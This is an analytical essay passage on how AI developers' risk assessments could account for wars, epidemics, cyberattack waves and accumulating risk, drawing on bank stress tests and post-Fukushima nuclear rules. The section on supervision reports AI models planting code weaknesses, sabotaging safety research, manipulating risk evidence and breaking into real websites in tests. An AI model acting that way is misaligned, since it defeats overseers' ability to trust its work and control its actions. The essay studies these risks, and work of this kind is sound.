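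These two cases suggest that a developer cannot assume a war will harm only the countries fighting it. If an AI model helps one side write malware, the malware may also disable hospital computers in a third country.

In a war zone, hacking may add little to what the armed forces can already do. Russian missiles and drones have done far more damage to Ukraine's grid than Russian hackers have. Engineers can switch the power back on within hours of a cyberattack like the one in 2015, but a destroyed transformer can take months to replace. A model that improved Russia's malware might therefore make less difference in Kharkiv than in a country that Russia wanted to harm without bombing it.

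It is harder to say whether war makes states more willing to use biological weapons. Japan used them against towns in China during its invasion. Britain and the United States developed such weapons during the Second World War but did not use them.

Investigators also struggle to establish who carried out an attack in wartime. The United States and Britain publicly blamed Russia for NotPetya in February 2018, almost eight months after the attack. Western governments took about eleven weeks to blame Russia for the Viasat attack. The war in Ukraine has since drawn in volunteer hackers on both sides, which gives investigators more suspects and governments someone else to blame. A deliberate outbreak in a war zone might be harder still to recognise, because natural outbreaks are common there and laboratories are scarce. The threat of punishment deters an attacker less if the victim is unlikely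 to work out whom to punish.

### Ukraine's defences

Cyberattacks did not shut down much of Ukraine in the first weeks of Russia's invasion, although many observers had expected them to. A week before the invasion, Ukraine's parliament had changed the law to let the government move its data to computers abroad. In April 2022, Ukrainian defenders and the Slovak security company ESET stopped malware that was about to disconnect electrical substations. Officials said about two million people would have lost power.

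Some cyberattacks still got through Ukraine's defences. Russian hackers caused a power cut in October 2022 during a wave of missile strikes. In December 2023, an attack on Kyivstar, the country's largest mobile operator, cut off about 24 million customers, some for days, and disabled air-raid warnings in several areas.

Ukraine's experience does not show that war generally improves defences against cyberattack. Ukraine had eight years of practice by 2022, and companies such as Microsoft gave it a great deal of help. A country under attack for the first time, or one whose allies were also at war, might have neither advantage. The water utility in the earlier example seems to be in a similar position.

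### Epidemics in war zones

War spreads disease mainly by destroying what normally prevents it. In Syria, estimated polio vaccination coverage fell from 91% in 2010 to 68% in 2012, and in 2013 the disease returned after 14 years. In Yemen, bombing and fuel shortages disrupted water supplies, and fewer than half of health facilities were fully working. Health workers there had recorded more than a million suspected cases of cholera by the end of 2017.

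Health workers can still respond to outbreaks during a war. In Yemen's cholera epidemic, about 2,200 people died, or roughly 0.2% of suspected cases. Many of those cases were probably something else, so the true death rate was probably higher, but treatment centres kept most patients alive. The war seems to have increased the number of people who fell ill more than it increased each patient's chance of dying. In Gaza, polio appeared in 2024 for the first time in 25 years, and health workers vaccinated more than half a million children during agreed pauses in the fighting.

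The largest current example is the Ebola epidemic in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. By 2 December 2026, the country had confirmed 12,550 cases and 6,209 deaths, according to the World Health Organization bulletin *Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026). More than 90% of recent cases were in Ituri and North Kivu, two eastern provinces where armed groups are active. Health workers try to check daily on everyone who has been near a patient so they can isolate new cases early. WHO wants them to reach 95% of these contacts, but in the last eight weeks they have reached between 79% and 84%. WHO attributes the shortfall to insecurity, shortages of money and transport, poor mobile coverage, and people's fear and displacement.

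WHO reported 2,124 confirmed cases as of 15 July and 7,890 as of 23 September. The country confirmed about 82 new cases a day over those ten weeks and about 67 a day over the ten weeks to 2 December. The epidemic has slowed somewhat but is still large, and in late November WHO called for better security and faster research.

Fighting is only part of the explanation. An earlier Ebola epidemic struck the same two provinces between 2018 and 2020, also amid violence, and infected about 3,500 people. Health workers had an effective vaccine then, but it was designed for a different Ebola virus from this year's. Uganda, which borders both provinces, also had cases this year, but by mid-July it had gone more than three weeks without a new one. Its more secure health service probably helped, though it also had far fewer cases to deal with.

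Righetti's estimate for a deliberate epidemic would rise in a place like eastern Congo mainly because more people would be infected and they would receive worse care. Failed containment adds little to the estimate.

### Who is living in a crisis in late 2026

The world had 65 conflicts involving at least one government in 2025, the most since 1946, according to The Week's *2025 saw most wars since WWII* (2026). These conflicts and other political violence killed about 245,000 people. The figures come from the Peace Research Institute Oslo, which uses Uppsala University data.

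The biggest wars have continued into the winter. Russia's invasion of Ukraine is at a stalemate, and CFR's *War in Ukraine* reported in October that US-mediated talks had not produced a ceasefire. Mathis (2026), in *Is the ‘metastisizing’ war in Ukraine about to spin out of control?*, describes fears that this war and the US-Israeli conflict with Iran are leading to a new kind of world war. WHO's list of current emergencies includes Ukraine, the Middle East, Sudan, the Palestinian territories, Ebola and a rise in cholera.

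Conditions differ enormously between countries. Global Armed Conflicts Map's *World Conflict Map* (2026), which compiles the Uppsala data, lists 94,685 deaths in the Russia–Ukraine war in the 12 months to September 2026, about half the total across all the conflicts it tracks. It lists 23,677 for the conflict between Iran and Israel, 9,891 for Sudan and none for the Taiwan Strait. Reported deaths are a rough guide to conditions at best, because fewer people are counting in Sudan than in Ukraine, and because death counts do not show whether hospitals are working.

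In Kharkiv, Khartoum or the towns of Ituri, "a world already in crisis" is a description. In Osaka or Toronto it is a hypothesis. A developer that releases a model worldwide is releasing it in all of these places at once, and so the earlier average over good and bad times also has to be an average over places. Suppose that 5% of the world's people live in a severe crisis, and that an attack there kills 2.5 times as many people as it would elsewhere. If attacks struck at random, the worldwide average would be 7.5% higher than an assessment based on ordinary conditions:

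0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 2.5 = 1.075.

If half of all attacks struck places in crisis, because wars are fought there, the average would be 75% higher. These numbers are invented, and a developer would need data on where attacks happen to replace them. But the 5% does not depend on a forecast. A developer that assumes working hospitals and a functioning government everywhere is already wrong about eastern Congo, even if no crisis reaches the countries where most of its customers live.

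In the table, "no evidence" marks effects for which these studies and events do not establish even a direction.

| What a crisis could change | Pandemic | War |
|---|---|---|
| Interest in biological weapons | Little change among organised groups after COVID-19 | No evidence |
| Interest in cyberattacks | Higher among some extortion gangs; size unknown | Higher among states that are fighting; size unknown |
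| Chance of stopping a biological attack before it happens | No evidence | No evidence |
| Chance of stopping a cyberattack | Probably lower in hospitals; size unknown | Higher in Ukraine for some attacks; no evidence elsewhere |
| Spread of a new disease | Far lower during distancing if it is about as contagious as influenza (99% fewer US admissions); less effect on more contagious diseases | Higher; size unknown |
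| Deaths among people who reach a hospital | About 1.25 to 1.3 times as many for COVID-19 patients; mixed results for others | Probably higher; size unknown |
| Time needed to recover from a cyberattack | No evidence | No evidence |

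## When AI itself adds to the crisis

AI did not cause any of the pandemics, wars or blackouts described so far. But if released models help cause a crisis, developers will assess the next model in a world that earlier releases have partly shaped. They will then have to ask whether a model makes a crisis more likely, as well as how much harm it could do during one.

### Crises as risk factors

In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord applies the medical idea of a risk factor to existential catastrophes, by which he means human extinction or the permanent loss of humanity's potential. Just as smoking makes heart disease more likely, a war between great powers could make an existential catastrophe more likely without being one itself. Ord measures a factor's contribution by how much the total risk would fall if the factor were removed. He guesses that existential risk over the next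 century would fall by about a tenth if people knew that the great powers would stay at peace.

The same method works for smaller disasters. Suppose the world spends 10% of its time in a severe crisis, and the yearly chance of a catastrophic attack is 3% during a crisis and 1% otherwise. The average is 1.2%, so crises contribute 0.2 percentage points. Now suppose that a series of AI releases doubles the time spent in crisis to 20% and changes nothing else. (All these numbers are invented.)

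| What the assessor assumes | Yearly chance before the releases | Yearly chance after them |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary conditions | 1% | 1% |
| A crisis at all times | 3% | 3% |
| An average over good and bad times | 1.2% | 1.4% |

The first two assessors find no change because each has fixed the state of the world in advance. A developer that always assumes a crisis is cautious about what its model could do in one, but it will never notice that the model makes crises more common. A developer that reassesses when conditions change would use the 3% figure on more days than before, but nothing in its assessment would connect the extra days with AI. Averaging captures the effect, as long as the assessor keeps updating the share of time spent in crisis.

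The table counts only later attacks, but crises also kill people directly, as the Iberian blackout did without any attacker. If a model helped someone bring down a power grid, the blackout itself could easily kill more people than any later attack it made worse.

### Decisive and accumulative catastrophe

The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh takes the idea further in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2025), which distinguishes decisive catastrophes from accumulative ones. A decisive catastrophe is sudden, such as an extremely capable AI system seizing control. In an accumulative catastrophe, many smaller harms weaken society until it collapses under a shock it could once have survived. In Kasirzadeh's main scenario, manipulation, insecure computer systems, surveillance, lost trust, economic disruption and rights violations reinforce one another for years. Cyberattacks then cut the power on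 several continents, and the weakened societies cannot recover.

In *The AI Risk Spectrum*, Grey and Segerie (2025) divide what they call systemic risks the same way. These risks come from how AI fits into society rather than from one misused or misbehaving model. The accumulative ones include mass unemployment, concentration of power, and people's growing dependence on AI for thinking they used to do themselves.

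One objection is that such a collapse would have so many causes that nobody could say how much of it was due to AI. Grey and Segerie accept that responsibility for systemic risks is spread across many actors. But doctors face the same difficulty with smoking, and Ord's test suggests estimating how much the risk would fall without AI's contribution, though the estimate may be very rough.

The accumulative view is also hard to disprove, since almost any layoff or data breach could be described as a step towards collapse. Kasirzadeh relies more on a scenario and the theory of complex systems than on measured trends. A fair test might be whether societies are taking longer to recover from shocks of similar size, but the cyberattacks on Maersk and on Ireland's health service are too different to show a trend.

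The most serious objection is that societies recover. Europe recovered from the Black Death, which killed about a third of its people. Grey and Segerie class that as catastrophic rather than existential, and they cite researchers who consider an irrecoverable collapse possible but extremely unlikely. This is a good reason to doubt that accumulated harms would end civilisation. It matters less for frontier risk assessments, whose thresholds start at 50 deaths in one document and thousands in another. A weakened society can lose thousands more people to an attack than it otherwise would and still recover within a few years.

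### Ten releases at 5% each

The Frontier Model Forum's "risk creep" is a simple case of accumulation. Suppose each of ten releases raises a background risk, such as the yearly chance of a major attack on a power grid, by 5% of its current level. Together they raise it by 63%:

1.05¹⁰ ≈ 1.63.

If the yearly chance began at 1%, it ends at about 1.6% after ten releases. A developer that compares each model with the world just before its release finds a 5% increase every time, so all ten models pass if its limit is 10%. If the developer measures from a fixed starting point instead, the second release already exceeds the limit, because the total increase is then 10.25%.

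Holding back the tenth model would reduce the total increase only from 63% to 55%. If ten companies had each released one model, each could truthfully report that its own contribution was small.

The sum is right only if every release helps attackers in a new way. When releases give attackers much the same help, their effects overlap, just as a second model with the same hacking skill added nothing in the water-utility example. Ten near-identical models might therefore raise the risk by little more than the first one did.

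It also assumes that nobody repairs the damage, but companies fix flaws and replace old systems, and police arrest gangs. The next table shows what happens if defenders undo part of the accumulated increase after each release.

| Share of the increase undone after each release | Total increase after ten releases | Total increase in the long run |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63% | No limit |
| A tenth | 35% | 82% |
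| A fifth | 21% | 25% |

The objection from recovery is a strong one. If defenders undo a fifth of the added risk after each release, the risk levels off at a quarter above where it started. But the result depends heavily on how much they can undo before the next release. If they undo only a tenth, the long-run increase more than triples, and if they undo less than about 5%, the risk keeps rising.

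The pace of AI development therefore matters even if each model is no more dangerous than the last. Google's safety framework treats automated AI research as a potential threat to society's ability to manage AI risks. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has a threshold for AI systems that do the work of its researchers or dramatically speed it up. A doubling in the pace of AI progress, plausibly because of automated research, would be one way to meet it. Anthropic warns that all the other threats it considers could then develop very quickly. In an amended securities filing in November 2026, it said it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed in current ones.

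### Anthropic's marginal and absolute ratings

Risk creep is one reason to report absolute risk as well as marginal risk. In its policy, Anthropic promises to acknowledge when a model poses significant risk in absolute terms, even if that model's share is fairly small because other developers have similar models. The policy defines a marginal argument as one that takes into account the risks "unavoidably posed by other AI systems". One company may be unable to avoid those risks, but if every company treats the others' models as unavoidable, none takes responsibility for the total risk.

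In its February 2026 report, Anthropic rated both the marginal and the absolute risk of sabotage by its own models as "very low but not negligible". It rated the risk from automated research as very low and the risk from new chemical and biological weapons as low, with substantial uncertainty.

Mowshowitz says the August report still covers both kinds of risk, and he approves of the practice. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic raised its rating for misaligned AI in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents. Mowshowitz points out that the company did this even though cyberattacks are not among its core threats. He also notes that the ratings have no strict definitions. A 63% increase could therefore fall entirely within "low" without readers being able to tell.

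Outside reviewers can check some of the reasoning. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the February section on automated research and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic then planned changes to the public version.

Anthropic's absolute rating also assumes that every developer has models and practices like the company's own. If some have weaker safeguards, the real total risk is higher. For the marginal rating, Anthropic subtracts the risk from competitors' models, but it may have contributed to their development. According to Mowshowitz, the August report describes how other developers train their models on Claude's output, use Claude in their own research and pick up Anthropic's ideas, and how Anthropic's success attracts investment to the field. Mowshowitz adds that competitors also work harder when they fall behind. If a release brings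 a rival's equally dangerous model forward by six months, the release is partly responsible for the harm from those six months, but a marginal comparison made afterwards would count the rival's model as part of the background.

Anthropic already reasons about sabotage much as Ord does. Its February report describes eight ways a model might do harm, such as by corrupting safety research or planting weaknesses in code. None would directly kill large numbers of people, but each could create the conditions for a later catastrophe. Anthropic's example of a "very large" effect is a proportional increase of 50% or more in the likelihood of a global catastrophe. It reasons that the expected harm from a 50% increase is about half the expected harm from the catastrophic risks themselves. In the example of ten releases, the total increase passes 50% at the ninth. Anthropic could use the same method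 to estimate how much its models' users, as well as the models themselves, make the world more fragile.

### The cyberattacks of autumn 2026

Defenders had much more to do in autumn 2026 because attackers were using AI agents. On 24 November, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using these agents. According to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (November 2026), the attackers combined automated tools with cheap open models or with illicitly resold access to other models. The agency considered the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent than before, but not novel.

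These details matter for Anthropic's absolute rating. If every developer followed Anthropic's practices, the industry would not include the cheap open models that some of these attackers used. Because their weights are open, those models will remain part of the background for every later assessment.

Japan has the most striking figures. Its privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring, as Nippon.com reported in *Double Trouble* (November 2026). That is about 52 a day, up from fewer than seven. Many of the breaches are thought to involve AI, but the regulator does not count those separately. Its figures also measure reports rather than harm, and a single flaw in popular software can produce hundreds of reports at once.

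On 5 December, the FBI warned that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure around the world since at least October, according to Newsweek's *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks* (December 2026). The choice of targets suggests that the attackers were interested in systems whose failure can start a wider crisis, though the warning does not show how often the attacks succeeded.

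AI can also cause disruption when researchers use it to improve security. On 21 October, the developers of PHP, the programming language used by an estimated 70% of websites, released emergency fixes for two critical flaws. Security researchers had found the flaws in audits using OpenAI and Google models, The Next Web reported in *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (October 2026). News of the flaws leaked early, and many people feared that attackers would use AI to exploit them before website owners could install the fixes. The BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites, according to TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (December 2026). Five days after the release, SC Media UK reported successful attacks on a researcher's decoy servers but no mass exploitation.

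The four accounts describe more attacks and more work for defenders, but no collapse of a power grid or health service, so they do not describe a world in crisis. They also don't show how much of the rise any particular model caused, which a developer would need to know to replace the invented 5% with a real figure.

The UK agency thinks good security practice would have prevented nearly all the attacks it had seen. If so, a society that updated its software and trained its staff could keep the added risk small. The PHP flaws were a partial exception, because even careful website owners had to wait for a fix.

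But good practice takes people and time, and a rise in attacks uses up both. Suppose organisations face 1,000 attacks a month and stop 98% of them, so 20 succeed. If attacks rise eightfold and they still stop 98%, 160 succeed. If tired staff then fall behind on updates and stop only 90%, 800 succeed. These numbers are invented, but they show how the agency could be right about good practice while the damage still grew much faster than the number of attacks.

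### Supervision by overstretched institutions

The people who supervise AI systems could become overstretched too. In its February report, Anthropic considers serious sabotage very unlikely if people closely review a model's work, at least when the model cannot reliably do complex technical tasks. It considers such sabotage highly plausible if models routinely do important technical work with very little human oversight, though the likelihood also depends on the models' goals and on monitoring. A crisis that took reviewers away from this work would move an organisation towards the second case even if the model stayed the same.

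Governments may be especially exposed. Anthropic rated monitoring as only a weak protection against a model undermining decisions inside a major government. It relied more on the model's apparent lack of inclination to do so and on how little such models could do there. In a pandemic, a health ministry with half its staff ill might well give an AI system more authority than it would in a normal year.

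This is an inference, as we lack direct evidence that crises weaken the supervision of AI. Ireland's health service overlooked warnings for eight weeks during the pandemic, but PwC's account does not establish that COVID-19 was the reason, and the warnings had nothing to do with AI.

Supervision already fails in ordinary times. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the company's filters against help with biological weapons did not run on contractors' conversations from May 2025 until April 2026. About 50,000 people took part in those conversations, according to Mowshowitz. He also reports that, in tests, Anthropic's models had unintended internet access in 141,006 runs and broke into real websites in three incidents. Both failures can be explained without a war or pandemic, so an assessor should not assume that supervision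 works perfectly before a crisis, although these failures cannot show how a crisis would affect it.

Some crises may improve oversight of AI. Anthropic discovered the break-ins through a review it began after OpenAI's troubles with Hugging Face, and OpenAI paused some of its training after that incident. An emergency involving AI draws attention to AI systems, while a flood or a war is more likely to draw it away.

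Organisations short of staff will also be tempted to let AI systems check one another. Mowshowitz infers from the August report that people no longer do most of Anthropic's internal code reviews. In its policy, Anthropic anticipates that AI systems may eventually do much of the research behind risk assessments and might be able to manipulate the evidence. It recommends very high standards of evidence at that point, with careful checks on whether the evidence is genuine. Those checks would take a lot of skilled human work, which would be hardest to find during a crisis.

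## How banks and nuclear plants are assessed under bad conditions

Bank supervisors and nuclear regulators try to run their checks before a crisis starts. They specify bad conditions, then require a bank to hold enough capital, or a nuclear plant to have enough equipment, to get through them. Both have had to decide how bad those conditions should be and how much outside help a company may count on.

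### The Federal Reserve's hypothetical recession

A bank fails when its losses use up its capital, which is roughly the money its shareholders have invested plus the profits it has kept. Every year the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, estimates how much capital large banks would lose in a severe recession. The test covers banks with at least $100 billion in assets, though the smaller of these usually take part only every other year.

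The Federal Reserve begins its stress test by writing two scenarios, each with 28 variables. In its *2026 Stress Test Scenarios* (2026), the baseline is close to what professional forecasters expect. The severely adverse scenario is a hypothetical global recession, not a forecast. In it, investors suddenly become much less willing to take risks, asset prices collapse, and households and businesses cut spending.

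| | Baseline | Severely adverse |
|---|---|---|
| Unemployment (4.5% at the end of 2025) | Peaks at 4.6% | Peaks at 10% |
| House prices | Rise gradually | Fall 30% |
| Commercial property prices | Rise 4–5% a year | Fall 39% |
| Share prices | Rise 4–5% a year | Fall 58% |
| Interest rate on ten-year government bonds | Stays near 4.1% | Falls to 2.3% |

The banks supply data on their loans and investments, and the Fed uses its own models to estimate each bank's losses, income and capital over nine quarters. It also tests banks with large trading businesses against a sudden market shock, and some against the collapse of their largest trading partner.

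The main result is the ratio of a bank's highest-quality capital to its assets, with riskier assets counting for more. The 32 banks in the 2026 test would together lose nearly $708 billion, according to the Federal Reserve (2026). Their combined ratio would fall from 12.8% to 11.2% and then recover to 12.7%, while the legal minimum is 4.5%. The fall is small because the banks would also earn $719 billion before loan losses, about enough to cover the total losses, according to the Federal Reserve's *Results for Banks under the Severely Adverse Scenario*.

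The combined figure covers banks with very different results. First Citizens' capital ratio, for example, would fall from 11.2% to 6.7%. The Fed normally uses each bank's predicted fall to set its capital requirement, which is the 4.5% minimum plus a buffer. The buffer equals the predicted fall plus a year's planned dividends, and is at least 2.5 points. First Citizens would therefore need 9% before counting its dividends, enough to leave it at the minimum after a recession like the one in the scenario. However, the 2026 results will not change any requirements, because the Fed has frozen them until 2027 while it revises its models.

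The Federal Reserve bases the severity of its hypothetical recession partly on current economic conditions. Under its *Amendments to Policy Statement on the Scenario Design Framework for Stress Testing* (2019), unemployment in the severely adverse scenario usually rises by 3 to 5 percentage points, or by more if it would otherwise stay below 10%. In the 2026 scenario, unemployment started at 4.5%, so it had to rise 5.5 points to reach 10%. If it had started at 8%, a rise of 3 points could have been enough. The scenario therefore adds a smaller increase when unemployment is already high, which helps keep capital requirements from jumping just as a real recession begins.

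One commenter on that policy wanted the Fed to consider extraordinary shocks, such as a war with North Korea. The Fed replied that it already added risks it considered important, such as oil-price shocks and a sharp slowdown in China, whether or not they had happened before.

A severe scenario can still test for the wrong risks. Interest rates fall in the 2026 scenario, as they do in most recessions, and falling rates raise the value of the bonds that banks own. Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023 after rates had risen and its bonds had lost value. The bank had not yet taken part in the Fed's test, but a scenario with falling rates would not have exposed its main weakness.

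Publishing the scenarios in advance creates another problem. FindKnowDo's *FRB Finalizes 2026 Bank Stress Tests* reports an official's concern that banks could adjust their balance sheets to reduce the losses they expect the test to find. In *Statements on Stress Test Capital Buffer Extension*, Fed governor Michael Barr (2026) argued that inviting public comment on the models would make the tests stagnate, and that weaker tests would lose credibility.

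On 30 September, the Fed's board voted 6–1 to invite comment on its scenarios and models every year and to average each bank's results over two years, according to *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios* (Campbell, 2026). A Chinese-language report by Bao, *Fed Passes Stress-Test Reform by 6 Votes to 1*, adds that the averaging starts in 2028 and that the Fed expects the changes to halve the year-to-year swings in capital requirements. Banks will find it easier to plan, but requirements will respond more slowly when risks rise.

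### Working backwards from a loss

In an ordinary stress test, the assessor chooses a crisis and calculates the damage. In a reverse stress test, the assessor chooses the damage, often the bank's failure, and looks for a crisis that could cause it.

The European Central Bank ran a milder version in 2026, described in its *Geopolitical risk reverse stress test of euro area banks*. It told 110 banks to work out what sort of geopolitical crisis would cut their main capital ratio by at least three percentage points. That loss is somewhat larger than the 2.25 to 2.5 points that European banking sectors typically lost in bad years over the past two decades, but it would not bankrupt most banks.

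The banks came up with very different crises. About a quarter included a conflict in the Middle East, and others chose an escalation of the war in Ukraine or a breakdown in trade between China and the United States. Interest rates rose in some scenarios and fell in others, so the exercise could reveal a weakness like Silicon Valley Bank's as well as the usual dangers of a recession.

Some banks' models showed a loss of three points only in an implausibly severe crisis. The ECB points out that this could mean either that a bank is safe or that its model is not sensitive enough to bad conditions. Similarly, if an AI developer could find no crisis in which its AI model caused a catastrophe, the AI model might be safe, or the assessment might not be sensitive enough to crisis conditions.

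The ECB did not let banks assume any government support beyond what governments had already approved. It also noticed that many banks planned similar countermeasures, which may work less well if every bank takes them at once. For instance, a bank can raise cash by selling bonds, but it will get a poor price if its competitors are selling too.

### Capital that banks can use in a downturn

Bank regulators try to demand less capital in a crisis, even though banks are then in most danger, because raising requirements in a downturn can make the downturn worse.

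Suppose a bank has $12 billion in capital and must hold capital equal to at least 10% of its loans, so it can lend up to $120 billion. A recession then costs it $2 billion.

| The regulator's response | Requirement | Most the bank can lend |
|---|---|---|
| Raises the requirement | 12.5% | $80 billion |
| Leaves it unchanged | 10% | $100 billion |
| Lowers it | 8% | $125 billion |

With these invented numbers, a bank that was lending as much as it could must withdraw a third of its loans if the regulator raises the requirement, and a sixth if the regulator does nothing. If many banks do this at once, businesses that could have survived lose their funding, and more loans go bad. Lowering the requirement avoids this, but only if the requirement started high enough that the lower level is still safe.

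The countercyclical capital buffer is part of Basel III, the international banking standards that regulators agreed after the 2007–09 financial crisis. National authorities can raise the buffer from zero to as much as 2.5% of a bank's risk-weighted assets when lending grows too fast, then release it in a downturn. The Bank for International Settlements' *Countercyclical capital buffer (CCyB)* explains that the release is meant to stop capital rules from restricting lending and causing further losses.

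A bank that lends in several countries holds a buffer equal to the average of those countries' buffers, weighted by its lending in each. If 60% of its lending is in a country with a 2% buffer and 40% in one with a 0.5% buffer, its buffer is 1.4%. The requirement therefore reflects conditions where the bank's borrowers are, even if its headquarters are elsewhere.

In March 2020, in response to the pandemic, Britain cut its buffer rate from 1% to zero and Sweden cut its rate from 2.5% to zero. The United States had no buffer to release because its rules, which CustomsMobile reproduces, had set the initial rate at zero and the Fed had never raised it.

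Banks mostly did not use the other buffers they still had to hold. Governments paid wages and guaranteed loans, so losses were smaller than banks had feared. Many supervisors also restricted dividends. Large banks in the United States and the euro area ended 2020 with higher capital ratios than they started with, so the year was a weak test of whether banks would use their buffers if they had to.

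Banks might not use their capital buffers in a crisis. During the pandemic, euro-area banks with little capital above their buffers tended to lend less than banks with more. A bank that draws on its buffer faces limits on dividends and bonuses, and investors may take it as a sign of trouble. The Basel Committee, which sets the international standards, insists that buffers are not minimum requirements and that banks should be able to use them when necessary.

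Releasing the countercyclical buffer seems to have worked better. Authorities that had one found it helpful in several crises, including COVID-19, according to MLex's *Countercyclical capital buffers are useful tool for stability, Basel Committee says* (2024). But a pandemic does not follow a lending boom, so a country that waits for a boom before raising its buffer may have none to release. The Basel Committee (2024) reports that more countries now keep the buffer above zero even when risks are normal.

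### What a reactor has to survive

A nuclear reactor keeps producing heat after it shuts down because radioactive material in its fuel is still decaying. If pumps stop supplying water, the fuel can melt within hours. Most of those pumps need electricity, which normally comes from the grid.

To get a licence for a nuclear plant, its owner must show that the plant could withstand a list of specified accidents, known as design-basis accidents. In one, the largest pipe in the cooling system breaks. US rules require engineers to assume that the grid has also failed and that one other safety component does not work. They must show that the metal tubes around the fuel would still stay below 1,204°C. The extra component failure resembles the grid operators' N-1 rule, but engineers apply it to a plant where an accident is already happening.

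Engineers assume that a pipe break and a grid failure have both happened, so they do not have to estimate how often the two coincide. This makes the standard easy to check, but it provides little information about accidents that are not on the list. At Three Mile Island in 1979, a stuck valve caused a much smaller leak than the assumed pipe break would. Operators misread their instruments and reduced the flow of cooling water, and about half the reactor's core melted.

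Probabilistic risk assessment covers a wider range of accidents. Engineers list the events that could start one, estimate how often each occurs, and calculate the chance that each successive safeguard fails. As Wisakanto and colleagues explain, this lets engineers add protection where it does most to prevent damage to the reactor core.

As another invented example, suppose a plant loses grid power once in 20 years and has two diesel generators, each of which fails 2% of the time. If the failures are independent, the plant loses the grid and both generators once in 50,000 years. Now suppose a shared fault, such as contaminated fuel, also disables both generators 0.2% of the time. The plant then loses all three about once in 8,000 years. A third generator using the same fuel would help very little.

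Assessments of real plants showed that losing both the grid and the emergency diesel generators could add greatly to the risk of a meltdown. In 1988 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) adopted the station blackout rule, which requires each plant to cope with such a loss for a set time. Plants can rely on batteries and on pumps driven by the reactor's own steam, and some have a separate source of power. The required time depends on how reliable the generators are, how often the local grid fails and how long repairs usually take. For most plants it was four or eight hours.

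The rule made the plant responsible for the first few hours of a power cut and relied on someone restoring power by then. This was reasonable for ordinary power cuts, which made up most of the data, but much less reasonable for a disaster that destroyed the generators and blocked the roads.

### Fukushima

On 11 March 2011, an earthquake cut off Japan's Fukushima Daiichi plant from the grid. The three running reactors shut down automatically, and the emergency generators started as intended. About 50 minutes later, a tsunami roughly 14 metres high flooded the site. The plant's defences were designed for a wave of about six metres. In 2008 its owner, TEPCO, had calculated that a tsunami could reach 15.7 metres, but it treated the figure as tentative and did not build higher defences.

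The water disabled the generators or the electrical equipment that connected them to the reactors. It also flooded batteries, so operators in some control rooms could no longer read their instruments. They collected batteries from cars to get a few instruments working again.

Help was slow to arrive because the same disaster had struck the whole region. Damaged roads and heavy traffic delayed the trucks carrying generators. On 12 March, workers had just connected one to the plant when a hydrogen explosion damaged the cable. The government's local emergency centre, five kilometres away, had no filters to keep out radioactive dust, and its staff had to leave within days. More than 50 patients from nearby hospitals and nursing homes died during or soon after the evacuation. Grid power began to return to the plant only on 20 March, after three reactors had melted down.

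The earthquake and tsunami together cut off grid power, disabled the generators and delayed help, so multiplying the probabilities of these three events as if they were independent would have greatly understated the danger.

Small differences in which power sources survived had large effects. One air-cooled generator at Daiichi kept running and supplied the two reactors at the far end of the site, which did not melt down. At Fukushima Daini, 12 kilometres to the south, one grid power line kept working. Workers there laid about nine kilometres of heavy cable by hand and brought all four reactors under control.

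### The reforms after Fukushima

European governments responded by ordering stress tests of their own nuclear plants. Operators in 17 countries assessed how their plants would cope with earthquakes, floods, and the loss of electricity and cooling water. National regulators reviewed the results, and teams from other countries then checked the reviews.

The operators had to assume that their defences failed one after another, however unlikely that was. For each stage, they worked out how long the plant would last and looked for "cliff edges", points where slightly worse conditions would cause much more damage. For example, a wall that protects a plant from a six-metre flood may give no protection from a seven-metre one.

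The instructions also covered conditions outside the plant. Operators had to assume that no heavy equipment could reach the site by road, rail or water for 72 hours, and that even light portable equipment would take 24 hours to arrive. This is a societal baseline of a kind that AI frameworks lack.

The tests, which ended in 2012, found weaknesses but did not lead regulators to close any plants. At four reactors in two countries, operators would have had less than an hour to restore safety functions after losing all power or cooling water. The European Commission estimated that improvements across the EU would cost €10 billion to €25 billion. France set up a rapid-response force that can bring pumps and generators to a damaged plant within 24 hours.

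In March 2012, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) ordered every nuclear plant in the country to prepare for losing all its alternating-current power and its normal source of cooling water at the same time. Operators had to plan for this happening to every reactor on a site, as it had at Fukushima. The industry responded with a programme called FLEX, under which a plant relies first on installed equipment, then on portable pumps and generators stored on site, and finally on supplies from outside. Two national centres, in Memphis and Phoenix, can deliver more equipment within 24 hours.

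A portable FLEX pump can cool a reactor whether a flood, a storm or an earthquake has disabled the fixed ones, so FLEX does not depend on predicting which disaster will strike. The pump itself must survive, though, and when the NRC made the programme permanent in 2019, its commissioners disagreed about how much protection to require. A majority dropped a proposal that would have made plants protect the equipment against the floods and earthquakes in newer estimates, which were sometimes higher. Two of the five commissioners objected.

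### What carries over to AI

Bank and nuclear regulators make companies prepare for specified bad conditions in advance. A reactor cannot start up until its owner has shown that the reactor would survive the design-basis accidents. Banks are already operating when the Fed tests them, but they must hold enough capital to absorb the projected losses before any occur. AI developers could likewise be required to show, before releasing a model, that their safeguards would keep the risk acceptable during a specified crisis.

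Nuclear and bank regulators each use more than one approach to background conditions. Nuclear regulators always assume bad conditions for design-basis accidents, but average over good and bad conditions in a probabilistic assessment. Bank regulators assume a severe recession every year and also adjust the countercyclical buffer as the economy changes. AI developers could combine the four approaches in the same way.

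AI developers should not loosen safeguards in a crisis the way banks draw down their capital buffers. Banks hold that capital to use in bad times, but loosening a filter on dangerous requests during a blackout would help attackers when an attack could do the most harm. The warning about tightening does apply to AI, because a developer that restricts a useful model in a crisis may remove help that people need.

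The most useful lesson may be that developers should state how much outside help their assessments assume. European nuclear operators had to plan for 72 hours without heavy equipment, and the ECB ruled out new government rescues when assessing banks. Google gives no such figure for the "social adaptation" it expects after a model is stolen. A developer could give that figure without any new data on AI.

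### What does not carry over

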